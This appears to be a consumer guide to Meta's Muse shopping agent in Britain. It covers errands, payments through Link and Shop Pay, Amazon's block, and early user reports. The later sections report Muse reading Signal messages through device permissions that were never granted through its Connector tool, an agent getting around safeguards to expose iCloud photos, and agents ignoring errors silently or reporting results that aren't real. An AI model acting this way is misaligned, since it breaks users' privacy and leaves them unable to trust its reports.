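Household jobs often involve bargaining, which needs a different kind of limit. Meta said in its US launch post that Muse can negotiate for people, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. Someone trying to cut a broadband bill could write, "Get it below £30 a month, refuse any contract longer than 12 months, and show me the offer before you accept." The request to see the offer first matters because typing "yes" into a supplier's web chat could commit the user to a contract, and Meta's usual examples of actions that need approval are only emails and purchases.

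### Work that continues in the background

Muse then plans the job and starts on it in its own browser. When shopping for shoes, for example, it can check sizes, compare delivery estimates and prepare an order while the app is closed, according to GeekRadar. It is sensible to ask Muse to repeat the request and outline its plan before closing the app, because a misread date takes seconds to correct at that stage.

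The user has to notice when Muse sends an update or asks for approval. If Muse finds the boots at 11pm and the user replies at breakfast, the last pair may have sold, because most online shops don't reserve items in a basket. Fares can change even faster. After a long gap, the user should ask Muse to check the price and availability again before approving anything.

Muse can keep ongoing requests, such as watching for a price drop, in a Space. Faisal's two examples from the UK launch are a holiday savings tracker and a weekly family planner. A planner might check the calendar and the school's emails every Sunday and list what the family needs for the week ahead.

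A standing request needs a few more details than a single errand:

- how often Muse should check
- what result is worth a message
- when to stop

A user could tell Muse, "Check once a day until 20 December. Tell me only if the boots drop below £80. Stop if I buy a pair." The end date matters because deleting the chat may leave the request running. It is safer to end the request early in the Space itself.

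### The British partners

Faisal's list of Muse's British partners is the longest published, with 15 names. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) counts 14 "retail and travel partners", perhaps because it leaves out JustPark, a parking app that doesn't fit either description. AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026), an automated news summary, lists eight, all retailers, and omits Argos and Ocado. GeekRadar names four as examples. The shorter lists don't contradict the longest one, so 15 is the best available count.

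Launch coverage doesn't specify which partners let users connect an account and which Muse can reach only through their websites. Meta's examples of what a connection allows are reordering a usual shop and retrieving a booking, which suggests that supermarkets and travel companies are the most likely to offer connected accounts. This is an inference, as is the last column of the table, which is based on what each kind of business normally keeps in a customer's account.

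| Type of business | UK partners | What a connected account could add |
|---|---|---|
| Food and general retail | Sainsbury's, Ocado Retail, Marks & Spencer, Argos | Repeating an earlier order |
| Clothes and sportswear | ASOS, Debenhams Group, JD Sports | Finding the size bought last time |
| Electricals | Currys | Finding a receipt or delivery date |
| Beauty and nutrition | LookFantastic, Cult Beauty, MyProtein | Repeating an earlier order |
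| Travel and parking | Trainline, easyJet, Jet2, JustPark | Retrieving a booking |

The list of services in Muse's settings should show whether a user can connect an account with a particular company. Muse also connects to some global services, including OpenTable for restaurant bookings and Spotify for music.

The technical difference is whether the company offers an API, which lets other companies' software request information from its own. With an API, a supermarket can send Muse a structured list of last week's items. Without one, Muse has to find the list on a web page, where a redesign or pop-up can cause errors. tbreak, a technology site, reports that the US version uses the browser for services with no public API. "Website only" can include pages that aren't public, because the user can log in to the shop's website.

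A connection may also allow less than the user expects. For example, an airline could let Muse retrieve a booking but not make a new one, so Muse would still have to buy tickets through the airline's website.

Some of the biggest companies in British shopping and travel are missing from the list, including Tesco, Ryanair and British Airways. Muse can try to use their websites, but these companies haven't agreed to work with it and may block it.

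### Amazon's block on Muse

By 20 September, twelve days after the US launch, Amazon had stopped Muse from shopping on Amazon.com, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse, but Meta hadn't done so.

Amazon's stated reasons were that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself when it browses, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' logins. In a pop-up, Amazon told people who tried to use Muse on the site that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking its conditions of use.

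Meta's description of Muse's design only partly addresses the complaint about logins. Muse stores them, as Amazon suspected. Meta says Muse can't see them, but a shop can't easily verify that. The complaint about identification is stronger. Browsers routinely send websites a line of text naming themselves, and an agent could do the same. A shop could then distinguish an agent running a customer's errand from a criminal trying stolen passwords. But the shop could also easily block the agent, which is a drawback for Meta.

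Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, argued both sides. Companies normally shut out unauthorised software, and Gruber suspects that Meta does the same to other companies' agents on Instagram and Facebook. But Amazon couldn't stop a customer from sending a human assistant to buy something, and Gruber asks why a software assistant should be different. He expects Amazon to answer that it won't let Meta's software comb through its store and collect purchasing data. This weakens the comparison, because a human assistant works for one customer, whereas Meta runs the agent for millions and could learn a great deal about Amazon's prices and sales.

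Amazon also has a competing product. In May it announced Alexa for Shopping, which answers searches on its site with AI-written product comparisons, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). This gives Amazon a reason to keep outside agents away even if Meta fixed everything on the list, though Amazon's security concerns may still be valid.

In October, Amazon's American rival Walmart opened Agent Gateway, a direct link for outside AI assistants. AiSeek reports that a Muse user can sign in to Walmart and have Muse fill a basket, but that Muse doesn't get the account's purchase history. A link like this addresses the complaints about identification and logins, so those problems can be solved if both companies are willing.

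Bishop's report is about Amazon's American site. Amazon isn't among Muse's British partners, and according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), it also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Amazon is therefore likely to block Muse on Amazon.co.uk too, and switching to another agent probably won't help.

"The cheapest I found" may not be the cheapest available, because even a correct comparison by Muse covers only the shops it could reach. Suppose it finds a coffee grinder for £54 including delivery, but can't see that Amazon has it for £49. Amazon's assistant can likewise miss lower prices elsewhere if it compares only what Amazon sells. A shopper can ask Muse which shops it checked and which refused it access, then check Amazon themselves. This is worth doing for a television, but hardly for a £10 purchase.

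RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* explains that Muse also searches Shopify's product catalogue, which gives it easy access to the many shops that use Shopify's software and may affect its results. It is unclear how many British shops the catalogue covers, or whether Muse favours partners when it ranks products. Asking for at least one shop outside the partner list is a simple precaution.

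Trying to get around Amazon's block would be unwise. Its pop-up refers to conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed", which makes both the customer and Meta responsible for the breach. Resy has already threatened to delete the accounts of diners who use agents, and Amazon could do the same.

### What the UK version can't do yet

American reviews can give British readers the wrong idea of what Muse does. Tan (2026), in *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent*, tested the US version for two weeks for The New York Times and connected it to email and bank accounts. Muse phoned Tan's dental insurer, gave the member ID, answered a security question, waited on hold and put Tan through to a person about ten minutes after dialling.

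The UK version of Muse reportedly can't yet read bank statements, balances, investments or mortgage details, and its phone calls reportedly reach only US businesses. British rules may explain the limit on financial data, since firms that collect people's bank data for them generally need permission from the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

Without bank data, some household tasks need more work from the user. A holiday savings tracker can't update itself from a savings account, so the user has to type in each deposit. Muse can chase a refund by email, but it can't check the bank account to see whether the money has arrived. It also can't tell whether a £600 holiday would leave enough for the rent, which is another reason to put a spending limit in every request.

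Muse can still read any pay slips or lenders' letters in a connected inbox.

Muse's inability to make phone calls matters most for local services, because many garages, GP surgeries and small restaurants take bookings mainly by phone. Muse can look up the number, check the opening hours and write out what to ask, but the user has to ring. Bargaining over a bill is harder too, because some suppliers offer their best deals only to customers who call to cancel.

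PayPal isn't available in Muse yet either, though Meta says it is coming soon.

### Illustration: repeating a grocery order

This example and the train booking after it are hypothetical, and their prices are invented. The grocery order assumes that the user can connect a Sainsbury's account.

The user writes: "Repeat last Saturday's Sainsbury's order without the washing powder. Deliver this Saturday between 8am and noon. Keep the total under £90 including delivery. Suggest replacements for anything out of stock, but don't replace the nut-free cereal bars."

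Asking Muse for "last Saturday's order" is safer than asking for "my usual shop". Muse might take "usual" to mean the items the user buys most often, or the most recent order, which could have been for a birthday party.

Muse retrieves the order, which came to £84.60 before delivery. Removing the £9 washing powder leaves £75.60. Two special offers have ended, which adds £3.40 and brings the total to £79. The £6.50 coffee is out of stock, so Muse suggests another brand at £7.75, which raises the total to £80.25. The cereal bars are also out of stock, and Muse leaves them out as instructed. That saves £2.75 and brings the groceries to £77.50.

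The 8am to 9am delivery slot costs £7, for a total of £84.50, and the 11am to noon slot costs £4.50, for a total of £82. Both meet the request, so Muse has to ask the user which one to book.

The user now has three things to decide. The slot depends on who will be at home, which a calendar might show but Muse shouldn't assume. The coffee is a matter of taste. The cereal bars need the most care, because somebody in the house may have an allergy. Muse could search for another nut-free bar, but product pages can be out of date, so a person should read the label on the packet.

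British supermarkets often substitute items on the day of delivery, when staff find an empty shelf. The staff work from the supermarket's order and never see the user's instructions to Muse. If the cereal bars came back into stock and Muse added them, the user would still need to turn off substitutions for that item on the order itself, a setting that is easy to miss.

Muse then shows the basket, address, delivery slot and total, and asks for approval to buy. The user should answer fairly soon, because supermarkets usually hold a slot for only a limited time.

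### Illustration: booking a train

Two people in Bristol want to spend a weekend in London. One of them writes: "Book direct trains for two adults from Bristol Temple Meads to London Paddington. Go on Friday 18 December, arriving by 1pm, and return on Sunday 20 December after 4pm. We have a Two Together Railcard. Spend no more than £140 in total. If nothing fits, show me the closest option."

The request names the stations because Bristol and London both have several. It mentions the railcard because Muse can't apply the discount without that information.

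Muse searches Trainline and finds these fares for both people:

| Tickets | Total with railcard | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Advance, leaving at 8am | £74 | Railcard not valid on this train |
| Advance, leaving at 10.30am | £82 | Only the chosen trains, no refund |
| Off-Peak return | £126 | Choice of off-peak trains, refundable for a fee |

The cheapest result relies on a Two Together Railcard, which isn't valid before 9.30am on weekdays, so the couple's tickets would be invalid for their Friday journey. Muse should discard that option, and a good booking site should warn about it. The user should check anyway, because a passenger with an invalid ticket may have to pay again on the train.

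The other two options both meet the request, so the choice depends on the couple. Off-Peak tickets cost £44 more but let them change which train they take home. The Advance tickets are better value if they have a fixed dinner on Sunday night, but the extra £44 could be worth paying if one of them has a sick parent and may need to cancel. Muse can explain the difference, but it shouldn't choose the cheaper tickets just because the request included a spending limit.

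If the couple choose the Advance tickets, Muse selects two seats together and takes the order as far as payment. The user then checks the dates, stations, departure times and railcard, and whether the total includes a booking fee. Trainline often charges one, but train companies' own websites generally don't, so the couple might first ask Muse to look up the same trains on the operator's site. If they are happy with the order, they tap to approve the purchase.

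Booking a flight takes the same steps but leaves more room for expensive mistakes. The names have to match the passports, but an email account or old shop order may have a nickname or a previous surname. "London" could mean Gatwick, Luton or Southend, and a late flight into the wrong one may cost more in taxis than it saved. The cheapest easyJet fare covers only a small under-seat bag. If Muse compares a £45 fare without a cabin bag to a £60 fare with one, and adding the bag costs £25, the £45 fare ends up £10 more expensive. The request should therefore list the passengers' full names, the airports and the bags, and the user should check all of them before approving the booking.

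## How Muse pays with Link or Shop Pay

Muse can pay a shop through Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe, or through Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout for shops that use its software. With both, the user approves the purchase and Muse never receives the user's own card number. GeekRadar reports that Meta supports both in the UK, but Stripe's documentation doesn't list Britain among the countries where Link works with agents. British users will probably have to rely on Shop Pay for now and pay some shops themselves.

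### How a Link payment works

Ordinary Link saves a person's card so they can pay quickly at shops that accept Link. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced Link's wallet for agents before Muse launched. The wallet lets software request payments from the person's existing Link account.

The user starts in Muse and signs in to Link, or creates a Link account with identity and payment details. They then set up a passkey, a login stored on their phone or computer that they unlock with a fingerprint or face, and authorise the connection. They only have to do this once.

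Suppose a user asks Muse for walking boots. Muse finds a pair, puts it in the basket, goes to the checkout and sends Link a spend request for permission to spend up to a certain amount at a certain shop. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, requires each request to include an explanation of at least 100 characters for the user to read. The agent can also list the items and the delivery charge, but it doesn't have to.

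Next, the user approves or refuses the total in the chat, according to Stripe's September announcement about Muse. Link's FAQ says that every purchase requires a passkey, Face ID or Touch ID, and that passwords are not accepted. Most likely, the user sees the total in the chat and then confirms it with a fingerprint or face scan on their phone.

The FAQ gives two deadlines for answering a request, 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another. According to Stripe's developer guide, a request stays open for 30 minutes, but by default the agent stops checking for an answer after 10, which may explain the difference. It is unclear which setting Meta chose, so answering within 10 minutes is safer. If the request expires, the user pays nothing and can ask Muse to try again.

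After approval, Link puts a hold on the user's card for the approved amount. It gives Muse a token or temporary card number for that one purchase, which Muse uses at the checkout. The final cost then replaces the hold. Some shops take up to seven days to collect the money, and until then the payment shows as pending. On a bank statement it may appear as "LINK*" followed by the shop's name.

An approval can go through even if the order fails, for example because the shop's website crashes. Link therefore advises people to check its activity page and the shop's order history before they approve another request for the same purchase. Stripe also lets developers label each request, so that Link doesn't create a duplicate if an agent resends one after an error.

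### Who sees what

The table shows how Link is designed to divide the information about a purchase among the companies involved. The entry for Meta is also based on what the company has said about the Muse Secure VM.

| Party | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | The item, shop, delivery address and total | The user's real card number |
| Stripe, which runs Link | The real card or bank account, the shop, the amount and Muse's explanation | The rest of the chat, unless Muse includes it in the explanation |
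| The shop | The order, the delivery address and a token or temporary card number | The real card number |
| Meta | Potentially the chat and activity log, because Meta can technically access the ordinary VM | The real card number, if the user enters it only in Link |

When Muse pays with a virtual card, software on Muse's side has to type the temporary number into the shop's form. Stripe advises developers to save that number in a separate file to keep it out of the text the language model reads. It is unclear whether Muse does this. A leak would matter less than the leak of a normal card number, because the temporary one soon stops working.

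Link can also let an agent read a customer's balances and transactions. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* describes this as a separate capability, available only to US customers, so an agent can have permission to pay without permission to read this data. When connecting Link, it is worth checking which of the two permissions the consent screen mentions.

### Which route a purchase takes

How Muse pays depends mainly on the shop's checkout. Stripe's September announcement describes two options for American users. At the more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the card or other payment method the user has saved in Link. At other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase.

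Saved payment methods are more reliable because Muse has less to fill in. Stripe's guide describes a hidden field in some checkout pages where an agent can enter a code called a Link Pay Token. The page then replaces its empty card form with the customer's saved card and fills in the addresses. Muse probably uses these tokens at shops that accept Link, though Stripe's announcement doesn't mention them.

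A virtual card has a number, expiry date, security code and billing address like any other card, so it should work with an ordinary payment form. In Stripe's example, the card expires after 12 hours. Payment may still fail at the form, because many shops use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) or other bot detection, and software typing in card details looks a lot like a fraudster's bot.

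Stripe's guide also describes the Shared Payment Token, which is for shops whose software can take payment directly from an agent without a checkout page. The token lets the shop charge the customer's saved payment method, and Link can limit the token to a particular amount, currency and seller. Stripe's announcement about Muse doesn't mention these tokens, so there is no good evidence that Muse uses them.

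Shop Pay covers shops that run on Shopify. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported the agreement on 22 September, two weeks after the US launch. With Shop Pay, Muse uses the payment and delivery details the customer has already saved with Shopify.

According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected the US app's code on launch day and found separate checkout modes for Shopify, Link and the browser. Each asks the user to choose Allow or Deny, and a user who denies all three can pay on the shop's own website. The Shopify mode exchanges structured data with the shop's software, so it should be more reliable than the browser mode.

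Not every Shopify shop will accept payment this way. Shops decide separately whether to appear in the product catalogue that Muse searches and whether to allow direct checkout, according to Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*. Muse may therefore find a jumper in the catalogue but have to buy it through the shop's website.

PayPal would add many more shops. *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that PayPal said in a post on 22 September it was working with Meta to let people check out through Muse at PayPal merchants worldwide. At the UK launch two months later, Meta still described PayPal checkout as coming soon.

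### Does Link work with Muse in the UK?

Muse probably can't pay with British Link accounts yet. Stripe's September announcement offers the service to US consumers. Two days after the UK launch, Stripe's documentation still limited agent payments to customers in the US and Canada. Link's FAQ also lists Mexico, Japan and Singapore. The lists may differ because Stripe updates its pages at different times, but none of them includes the UK.

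The evidence that Link is available in the UK is weaker. GeekRadar names Link in its report on the UK launch, but links to Stripe's announcement for Americans to explain it. PPC Land noticed that Link's page on purchase protection gives its limits in pounds, which might suggest that the service covers Britain, but the same page carried a notice that the feature wasn't available in the reader's region.

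Stripe may have opened the wallet to British accounts on launch day without updating its documentation. Users should be able to check within a few minutes by trying to connect Link in Muse, because Link shows "Not available in your region" to people it can't serve.

Some British shoppers will find that message confusing, because they already pay with Link. Stripe offers ordinary Link checkout to customers everywhere except India, but an ordinary account doesn't automatically include the agent wallet. Eligibility depends on the country where the person created the account, and changing the address later doesn't change it. Link tells people whose account is from an unsupported country to open a new one with accurate details for a supported country, which a UK resident with a British card can't truthfully provide.

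Without Link, a British user can pay with Shop Pay at participating Shopify stores, but not at Sainsbury's, easyJet and other big partners that have their own checkouts. There, Muse may be able to use a card saved in the customer's account with the shop. Meta mentions saved payment methods in its rule on approvals, which suggests that it expects this. Otherwise, the user can take over Muse's browser at the payment page and enter the card details there. As with passwords, they shouldn't type card details into the chat.

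### Cards and the bank's identity check

Neither Meta nor Stripe has published a list of British cards that work with Muse. Whether an agent can use a card through Link depends on the card's brand, currency and country of issue, the account's country, and the agent. A card that works in ordinary Link checkout may therefore fail when an agent tries to use it.

Shop Pay looks more promising for British cards. Hwang (2026) reported in *Shopify adds Visa, Mastercard, AmEx token technology for AI agents* that in October Shopify added technology from the three card networks that lets an authorised agent pay with a token instead of the card's details. Nearly all British debit and credit cards belong to one of those networks, so a card's network is unlikely to prevent payment. It is less clear which British banks support the tokens, or whether Muse's version of Shop Pay uses them yet.

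The bank may also check who is paying. For many online payments, British rules on strong customer authentication require customers to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone they own and a fingerprint or passcode. For cards, banks usually do this through 3D Secure, which asks the customer to confirm the payment in the banking app or enter a code from a text message. Small or low-risk payments can be exempt.

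After a user approves a purchase in Link, the card issuer may still ask for a 3D Secure check. Link sends the user to a page to complete it, and the spend request then continues without a second approval. If the user doesn't complete the check, Muse has to create a new request. Someone who puts their phone away right after approving a purchase could miss the bank's message and not realise that the purchase hasn't gone through.

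There is no published description of how the check works when Muse uses Shop Pay. It will probably appear in the banking app, as it does when customers shop on the website themselves. Customers should complete it there and never give Muse a security code in the chat. The code is meant to show the bank that the customer is present, and banks generally tell customers not to share it with anyone.

### Approving each purchase or a budget

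Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* lists Muse among the agents Link works with. Link says customers can either confirm purchases one at a time or "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". Meta, however, tells British users that every purchase needs its own approval.

Meta's rule applies specifically to Muse in the UK, while Link's page is general advertising for many agents and is labelled as covering the US. Link also requires approval for every purchase, according to its FAQ. Hill wrote at the wallet's launch that people had to review each request, and that Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. The budget option may therefore refer to a feature that some agents have or will get later. If Link extended it to the UK, Meta would still have to change its rule before Muse could use it.

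A user can still put a budget in a request, such as "£100 or less including delivery". Muse uses the budget to decide which boots to consider, but the budget doesn't authorise Muse to buy them. Link also limits how much an agent can spend, and the limits may depend on the user's buying history. Users can't raise these limits, and purchases within them still need approval.

### Illustration: a delivery charge that changes

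This example uses invented prices and assumes that Link has opened its agent wallet to British accounts. As in the earlier example, the user asks Muse for women's walking boots in a UK size 6, by Friday, for £100 or less including delivery.

Muse finds a pair for £84. Standard delivery adds £4.95, bringing the total to £88.95. The user approves that total. Link then puts a hold on their card and gives Muse a virtual card with a limit of £88.95.

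On the last page of the checkout, the shop's website replaces standard delivery with express, because standard would now arrive on Saturday. Express costs £9.95, so the total rises by £5 to £93.95.

If Muse notices the change, it can ask Link to raise the limit to £93.95, but the user must approve the new total. If Link can't raise the limit, the card still works for up to £88.95, and Muse can cancel the request and create another. If Muse submits the order without noticing the change, the payment should fail because it exceeds the limit. Muse then has to send a new request for the correct amount.

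In each case, the user decides whether getting the boots on Friday is worth another £5. The user still has to approve the new total, even though it is under the £100 in the original request.

This protection is weaker if Muse asks for more than the basket costs. It may have a reason to, because some checkouts show the delivery charge only after the customer enters a card. If Muse had requested £95 and the user had approved it, the shop could have taken £93.95 without further approval. If the request is for a round figure that doesn't match the basket, it is worth asking Muse what the difference is for.

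The limit may not always prevent overcharging either, since Link's FAQ includes instructions for customers whose shop charged more than they approved. Neither Meta nor Shopify has published equivalent guidance on what happens with Shop Pay when the total changes after approval.

### What a limited card can't prevent

Now suppose the delivery charge stays the same, but Muse selects a size 5 instead of a size 6. Both sizes cost £84, so the total is still the £88.95 the user approved, and the payment goes through. The card limits how much the shop can charge but doesn't affect what the shop sends.

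| What goes wrong | Would the card stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Muse orders two pairs | Yes | The total would be £172.95 |
| The shop tries to charge the card again next month | Yes | The card works only once |
| A thief steals the number and tries it at another shop | Usually | The card soon expires, and Link can restrict it to one seller |
| Muse chooses the wrong size or colour | No | The price is the same |
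| Muse uses an old delivery address | No | The total is unlikely to change |
| The boots arrive after Friday | No | The shop has already charged the right amount |
| The shop is a fake | No | The user approved a payment to that shop |

Link states in its FAQ that approving a spend request covers only the amount, and that the customer is responsible for whatever the agent buys, even if it accidentally orders a different product from the one it showed them. British consumer law may divide the responsibility differently.

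Reading the approval request carefully helps, but Muse writes the explanation in it. If Muse has misread the page and mistaken size 5 boots for a size 6, the explanation may well describe them as a size 6. The shop's basket is better evidence. For clothes, tickets and anything that is hard to return, the user should open Muse's browser before approving and check the size, quantity, seller, delivery address and arrival date there. The user can still correct a mistake at that point by editing the basket.

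## What early users found and how to check a finished task

The BBC's technology editor used Muse for a week before the UK launch and had mixed results. On one job, Muse spent an hour waiting on an Amazon page, and on another it found train tickets but didn't book them. It also repeatedly asked for approval.

The most likely cause of the wait is Amazon's block on Muse, which the company justifies partly by how the agent handles logins. If the page was on Amazon.co.uk, the hour the BBC lost would be an early sign that the block also applies in Britain. But a page that never finished loading, or a puzzle meant to stop bots, would have looked much the same to someone waiting for a result.

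The train search is harder to judge. Muse may have failed at the checkout, or it may have stopped to wait for an answer it never received. Trainline is one of Muse's British partners, but the search took place before the launch, so the link between the two companies may not have been ready. Either way, Muse did only the part of the job that takes a person a couple of minutes on Trainline.

The approval requests are less surprising, because Muse must ask before every purchase and every email. They still matter, because users who get too many can start approving them without thinking. New users may well get the most requests in their first week, before they have given Muse any lasting permissions.

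### Other British accounts

Jonathan Bell wrote *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (2026) after a couple of weeks with the agent, and the design magazine Wallpaper published it four days after the launch. His complaints are mostly about Muse's manner. He describes a general consensus that it can overstep, push its way into conversations, defer too much to the user and create work around tasks that didn't exist before. The extra work is the most serious problem in a product meant to save time, since somebody has to read and dismiss each suggestion.

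Bell also thinks Muse is pointless without access to a person's inbox, calendar, messages and social media accounts. His list of permissions includes some banking, which the UK version reportedly can't do, so he may have used an earlier version or had the American one in mind.

Nick Baughan, Meta's director of global agencies, gave a happier account in a LinkedIn post marking the UK launch. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that he used Muse to shop for "a very specific jumper at a very reasonable discount" and to buy his wife earrings from Vinted, the second-hand marketplace. He works for the company that sells Muse, and people rarely post about failed purchases. The earrings purchase is still mildly informative because Vinted isn't one of Muse's launch partners. If his account is right, Muse can sometimes complete a purchase outside the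 partner list.

It is unclear how many people in Britain use Muse. The Media Leader had no UK figure on 3 December, but reported that daily users had grown from 2.1 million in October to 5.2 million by the end of November. *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* (Hall, 2026) reported that Muse became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US within ten days of its launch, overtaking ChatGPT. These figures don't show whether Muse does its jobs properly. People also download an app because they have seen it advertised, and Meta promoted Muse heavily to the 3.6 billion users of its other apps.

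Two recent British polls offer some background, though neither is about Muse. The research company Attest found that three-quarters of UK adults would hand financial tasks to AI, but few would let it move their savings or trade investments (Ingham, 2026, *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*). YouGov found that about three in five Britons aren't fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). The two results are compatible, since many people seem willing to delegate a chore to software made by a company they dislike, as long as a mistake wouldn't cost them much.

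### American tests from September and October

All the tests described here used the US version, which can read bank accounts and phone businesses.

The most positive review is from Tan, who gave Muse dozens of tasks over two weeks in September and called it the most useful AI app he had ever used. Besides the call to the dental insurer, Muse ordered groceries, scheduled meetings, booked restaurants, made a podcast and set line-ups for fantasy American football.

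On 23 September, the day after Tan's article came out, Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, described internal posts showing that contractors had placed some of the calls people made through Muse. Nothing suggests that a contractor made Tan's call, but a customer can't easily tell, so a successful call isn't firm evidence of what the software can do. Who is on the line also matters when the job involves a member ID and the answer to a security question. Some Meta employees raised privacy concerns about using contractors this way.

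Ordering a single pizza went worse. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*, also from September, found that setting up Muse took longer than the task itself. It compared this with a way of ordering that took less than 30 seconds, without shared logins, apps to connect or a failed checkout.

Tan and PYMNTS disagree less than their headlines suggest. Tan connected his accounts once and used them for two weeks, whereas PYMNTS weighed the entire setup time against a single pizza order. If setup takes 20 minutes and each successful errand saves five, Muse needs four successful errands to make up the setup time. Someone who wants help once a month may not reach four before their logins expire.

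In October, Radochia (2026), who had been slow to adopt AI, decided in *I tried Meta Muse for a week* that Muse was "actually pretty good". He liked how quickly he felt at ease with it and recommended it as a starting point for people new to AI. Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse to automate 10 tasks* was more enthusiastic, after testing tasks from reminders to trip alerts.

The tests with better results seem to be mostly about reminders, alerts and organising, while problems seem to arise at or near checkout. Tan's groceries are an exception, and there are too few tests to be confident. The pattern is plausible, though, because Muse can set a reminder on its own, but to buy something it has to get through a website that another company designed for people and may have protected against bots.

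### What Meta's own staff reported

Six days before the UK launch, Katie Paul's Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described complaints from inside Meta. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about undesired actions by Muse, many of them from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds the agent.

Some staff had received messages that seemed meant for other people, about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't asked for and products they hadn't ordered. One man's Muse normally sent him weather and tide information for fishing, but one day it also included the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account, to the cent. He had never discussed banking with it, and he feared it was sending him somebody else's details.

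Another employee got a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. She hadn't connected Signal to Muse and called the reminder "an extreme privacy violation". A colleague replied that on Android phones, Muse had permission by default to read push notifications, the alerts that apps show on screen.

Reuters then tried to reproduce this with help from Signal employees and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's social effects. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, it took the text from the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings, which help people with disabilities use their computers. Neither method used the Connector tool, where people choose which apps to link to Muse. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Bot Mutiny's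 *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026).

In these tests, Muse read Signal messages after the recipient's phone had decrypted them. It didn't break Signal's encryption, which protects messages as they travel between phones. That may not comfort the sister, who had chosen an encrypted app and had no say in whether Meta's agent saw her message.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". He told Reuters that Muse can access other apps only with permissions people explicitly grant, and that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations (information the model made up) that Meta had already dealt with.

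His reply is more convincing on the mix-ups than on Signal. A language model can invent a balance of $2,722.58 as easily as a round number, so the precise figure isn't evidence that the balance was real. The separate virtual computers should also make it hard for one user's balance to reach another user. But the language model runs outside them, so a leak is still possible, and Reuters couldn't establish which explanation was right. On Signal, the testers got the same result as the employee and concluded that the problem was continuing. Roberts may be correct that she granted the permission, if she tapped through a setup screen without realising what it covered, but she didn't expect it to cover her sister's messages.

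Reuters had heard similar worries before the US launch, and Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* repeats three of them. When an employee asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos. Another agent was supposed to watch a page for scarce tickets but stopped refreshing it. Agents also sometimes ignored errors without telling anyone. Meta told Reuters that it had since done enough security work to release Muse.

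Many other outlets covered the November story, including Fortune (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*) and The Next Web (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). They were retelling Paul's findings, so their reports of the Signal incident all rest on one investigation.

### How far to trust these reports

Every test above is one person's experience of a few tasks, and nobody has published a success rate for Muse. A clean run of ten tasks is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails one task in ten would still manage it about 35% of the time, and one that fails a quarter of its tasks would manage it about once in 18 tries. Both figures assume that the tasks are equally hard and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A single bad pizza order is even weaker evidence of how orders usually turn out.

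The internal posts have the opposite weakness, because employees wrote many of them in a group that exists to collect problems. They show what can go wrong but not how often. Meta gave no figure to support its phrase "isolated incidents" either. If Muse sent a false message to one in 10,000 daily users, most people would never see one, but 5.2 million daily users would receive 520 a day.

The reports provide enough evidence for a list of things worth checking. The failures differ mainly in how they look to the user, and a check that catches one kind may miss another.

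### Muse seems busy but has stalled

The hour on Amazon and the ticket page that stopped refreshing are both examples of a stalled task. If a website returns nothing, or keeps returning the same page, an agent may wait or retry indefinitely, and to the user this looks the same as real work. Asking Muse for an update may not help, because an agent can truthfully reply "still working on it" after making no progress for hours.

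Watching the live view of Muse's browser is the quickest way to check whether a task is still progressing. Otherwise, the user can look at the latest entry in the activity log, then look again five minutes later. If Muse is comparing several shops, a new entry should have appeared by then. If it hasn't, stopping the job and naming a different shop is better than giving Muse more time.

A time limit in the request also helps, for example "if you can't open a shop's page within five minutes, skip it and tell me". If Muse had followed that instruction, the BBC would have had a short delay instead of an hour-long one.

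A price watch is harder to check because the lack of an alert may mean that the price hasn't fallen or that Muse has stopped looking. The user can test the watch first with a limit above the current price. If the boots cost £90 today, the user can ask for a message when they cost less than £95. Once that message arrives, which should happen at the next check, the user can lower the limit to £80. This test only shows that the watch worked on the first day, so a user waiting for scarce tickets may also want a short daily report of the price or availability Muse found.

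### Muse reports a result that isn't real

Meta's staff received messages about orders they had never placed. A shopper is more likely to be hurt if Muse makes the opposite mistake and reports that a present is on its way when the payment failed or the shop cancelled the order. This is plausible because Muse reportedly tends to ignore errors, though the accounts from Meta's staff don't describe exactly that case.

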